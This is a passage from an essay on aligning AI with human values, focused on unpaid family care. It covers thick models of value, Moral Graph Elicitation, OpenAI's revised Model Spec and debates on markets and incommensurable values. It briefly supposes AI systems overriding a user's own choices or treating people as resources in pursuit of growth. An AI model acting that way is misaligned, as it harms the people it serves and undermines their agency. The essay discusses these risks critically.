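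In principle, social alignment would require a function that combines the welfare of everyone affected. Korinek and Balwit call this ideal unattainable and settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Most people would agree, for example, that giving the daughter a day's notice is better than giving her none, but they may disagree about how many of her lost workdays would justify freeing a bed for a stranger. Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws, markets and the design of the systems themselves to bring AI closer to what society can agree on.

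### Recording why something matters

A list of what people choose leaves out their reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when someone puts a career ahead of relationships, the choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or pressure. The paper also describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for a recommendation system, a count of daily users for a company and quarterly revenue for the market.

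"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people value, why they value it and how their values relate. The models restrict the form a value can take without settling which values are right, much as grammar restricts the form of sentences without settling what people say. The paper's examples of values most people would recognise include love, responsibility and community.

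The most developed example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a hard case, such as choosing how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The method keeps only considerations that aren't merely a means to something else. People who began with a slogan or a Bible verse often arrived at something more specific, such as whether the girl could talk to a mentor she trusted. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and these judgments form a graph.

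The method would record the daughter's time with her father as a value and her overtime as a way to pay for it. That distinction could prevent the mistake of keeping her at work because she has often accepted extra shifts. It would also account for a carer's need for money, since she might want it to keep her father at home.

The evidence so far mostly concerns whether people accept the method. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its results were fair, even if their own value didn't win. The method stops before anyone trains a model on the results, so that figure can't show whether a trained model would treat carers better. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

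Edelman and colleagues also suggest a way to bring such values into markets. An AI intermediary would negotiate for thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much they improved those customers' lives, as the customers define it. The company behind a companion app would then earn less if the father became lonelier. But if his daughter's visits kept him cheerful, the company might be paid for her work. They leave open how to measure social connection without inviting manipulation, and how to pay for benefits that depend on a whole community.

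### What OpenAI means by care

Many developers take the simpler approach of describing in ordinary language how a model should behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec aimed to make models useful, safe and "aligned with the needs of users and developers" while advancing the company's mission to benefit all of humanity (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not as one that models should pursue independently. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this is mainly direct alignment with limits on harm to others.

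OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes care in this list as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. This definition covers how a model should work rather than a good that it should protect, so it has little to do with care such as bathing a frail parent.

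The definition could still help unpaid carers. Suppose a manager asks GPT for the cheapest rota, and it would have one employee working at five, when she has to collect her father from a day centre. A model that attended to her circumstances would point out the clash, and the manager could then pay slightly more for a different rota or keep the cheap one. None of the five values specifies how much extra cost would be reasonable, so in practice the manager decides how much to spend on keeping her evening free.

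Written values work better when the carer is the user. If the daughter asks GPT to plan her week and says she wants Thursday evenings with her father, it can keep them free without needing a dollar value for them. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new version also has guidance on using past chats and memories, so she might not need to repeat herself every week.

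OpenAI doesn't want GPT to decide for her. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. GPT may suggest that she could regret missing Thursday, but it should not treat its prediction as her decision. This protects her from a system acting on its own estimate of the right amount of care. It also leaves her father dependent on what she asks for, because he isn't the user.

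Mowshowitz finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice but regrets two changes. OpenAI removed "love humanity" as its own section, and it moved the principle on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. The second change could affect unpaid carers, because burdens on them are often side effects, although Mowshowitz reports that the AI model Opus identified no practical difference.

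Edelman and colleagues object that text like this has no structure to keep its meaning stable. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind them. But a structured model of values would also need something to interpret it, and language models are already good at reading instructions in context. Compliance is the more immediate problem, as OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, Constantin reports. A developer could test compliance with the relevant part by asking a model for the same rota with and without a carer on the staff, and checking how often it mentions the clash.

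### Whether the economy has to change first

O'Neill and colleagues doubt that any value specification will be enough. They argue that aligning AI with human values means "first aligning our economic system with these values". In their view, companies competing for profit in a growth-driven economy will build AI that serves growth, and a powerful AI pursuing growth might treat people as resources. They propose limits on resource use, shared ownership of AI companies and public deliberation about what AI is for.

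Unpaid and meaningful work is important to their argument. They want machines to take over repetitive and dangerous tasks and leave people the teaching, caregiving and art that they enjoy. Markets may not produce that division. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs most exposed to automation in 2013 tended to be less satisfying, but this pattern had weakened or even reversed by 2023.

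They would fund a job guarantee with the gains from automation, because they fear a basic income alone would create a "meaning vacuum". This fits poorly with their own example of retired people, who have no jobs but often turn to community, care and learning. A basic income might also suit a daughter who is already busy caring for her father and needs money more than a job.

Growth has helped families, since richer countries can afford hospitals, pensions and washing machines. Enough growth can even outweigh the loss of all care, but the family in the example would do better to keep some. If an hour of paid work comes to produce twice as much, the best day has eight hours of paid work and four of care. It is worth 12, compared with 9.80 for a day of only paid work. A system that maximised output while reserving at least four hours for care would choose the same day, so growth and protection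 for care can work together.

O'Neill and colleagues reply that extra income adds little to well-being once people have met their needs, and that growth damages the environment in ways that efficiency gains rarely offset. The first claim is disputed, since many surveys find that reported well-being keeps rising with income, though each extra dollar adds less. Environmental damage is a serious reason to limit some kinds of growth, but it isn't directly relevant to whether a system will neglect unpaid care.

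Another defence of markets is that prices reflect what millions of people know about their own needs and costs, which no planner knows. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might overcome the difficulty of planning by working out people's needs and the most efficient ways to meet them. More computing power would help with the arithmetic, but it wouldn't show that a man prefers his daughter's soup to the day centre's lunch unless somebody asked him. Market prices don't show this either, because his daughter doesn't sell the soup, so this argument for markets is weakest for unpaid care.

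The claim that economic reform must come first is too strong. A hospital can change its discharge software this year to count the hours a family spends on care, and a developer can already train an assistant to protect a user's free evening. There is also little sign that developers train today's chat models to pursue growth. The argument is more persuasive about whether changes like the hospital's will last. A hospital that saves money by ignoring families will be tempted to drop the new rule at the next budget. Edelman and colleagues account for this by proposing to align AI and institutions at the same time.

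### Whether care and money share a scale

All the formulas so far assume that output and care can be added together. Garlow and Slaughter (2025), in *A Worldview of Care & a New Economics*, cast doubt on this with an example from the economist Tim Jackson. A group of new parents sit in a circle, feeding and soothing their babies. Economic measures record no value unless each parent passes their baby to the next parent and charges for looking after the baby they receive. The babies get the same service, but no longer from their own parents. Garlow and Slaughter conclude that care is both a service and a relationship, and that existing economic measures can't capture its value.

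In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson argues that people value different things in different ways, and that these ways don't reduce to wanting more or less of something. It makes sense to value a washing machine for its use and replace it when a better one appears. Someone who treated their father that way would be failing to love him, however high a price they put on him. On this view, giving care more weight in a formula repeats the mistake, because the formula still treats a daughter's company as something that enough output could replace.

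Ruth Chang, another philosopher, allows more room for comparison. She argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal, and she calls such options "on a par". Suppose the daughter can't say whether a job abroad would be better or worse than staying near her father. If the two were equal, an extra $100 a year would make the job better. The extra money probably wouldn't settle the matter for her, so the two weren't equal. Edelman and colleagues draw on Chang's work to explain how people reconcile conflicting values.

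A score such as *m* + *p* × *c* can't represent options that are on a par. It can only rank one above the other or make them equal, and one extra cent would break a tie. A developer could roughly represent parity by using a range of weights and letting the system choose only when every weight gives the same ranking. With the Canadian values for an hour of care, an hour of overtime at $15 would rank below care on every method, and an hour at $40 would rank above it on every method. At $22 the methods would disagree, so the assistant would ask the daughter. It should also ask her at $40, because she might still refuse the overtime. The values are based on wages for the service and leave out the relationship.

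Economists reply that every allocation implies a trade-off, whether or not anyone puts a number on it. A daughter who gives up $40 to spend an hour with her father values that hour at more than $40. A health minister who spends $1 million on a scanner instead of giving 500 carers a break values the scanner more than the break. If the minister refuses to put a figure on the carers' time, it may count for nothing in the budget. A published figure at least gives voters something to challenge.

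This is a good argument for making public trade-offs explicit, and the minister still has to choose even if Anderson is right. But people can make trade-offs without using a single exchange rate for all of them. The daughter may refuse $40 to work on Tuesday and accept $30 on Thursday, when her brother is visiting. If an assistant inferred a price from Thursday's choice and used it to plan the following Tuesday, it would send her to work on an evening when her father had nobody else.
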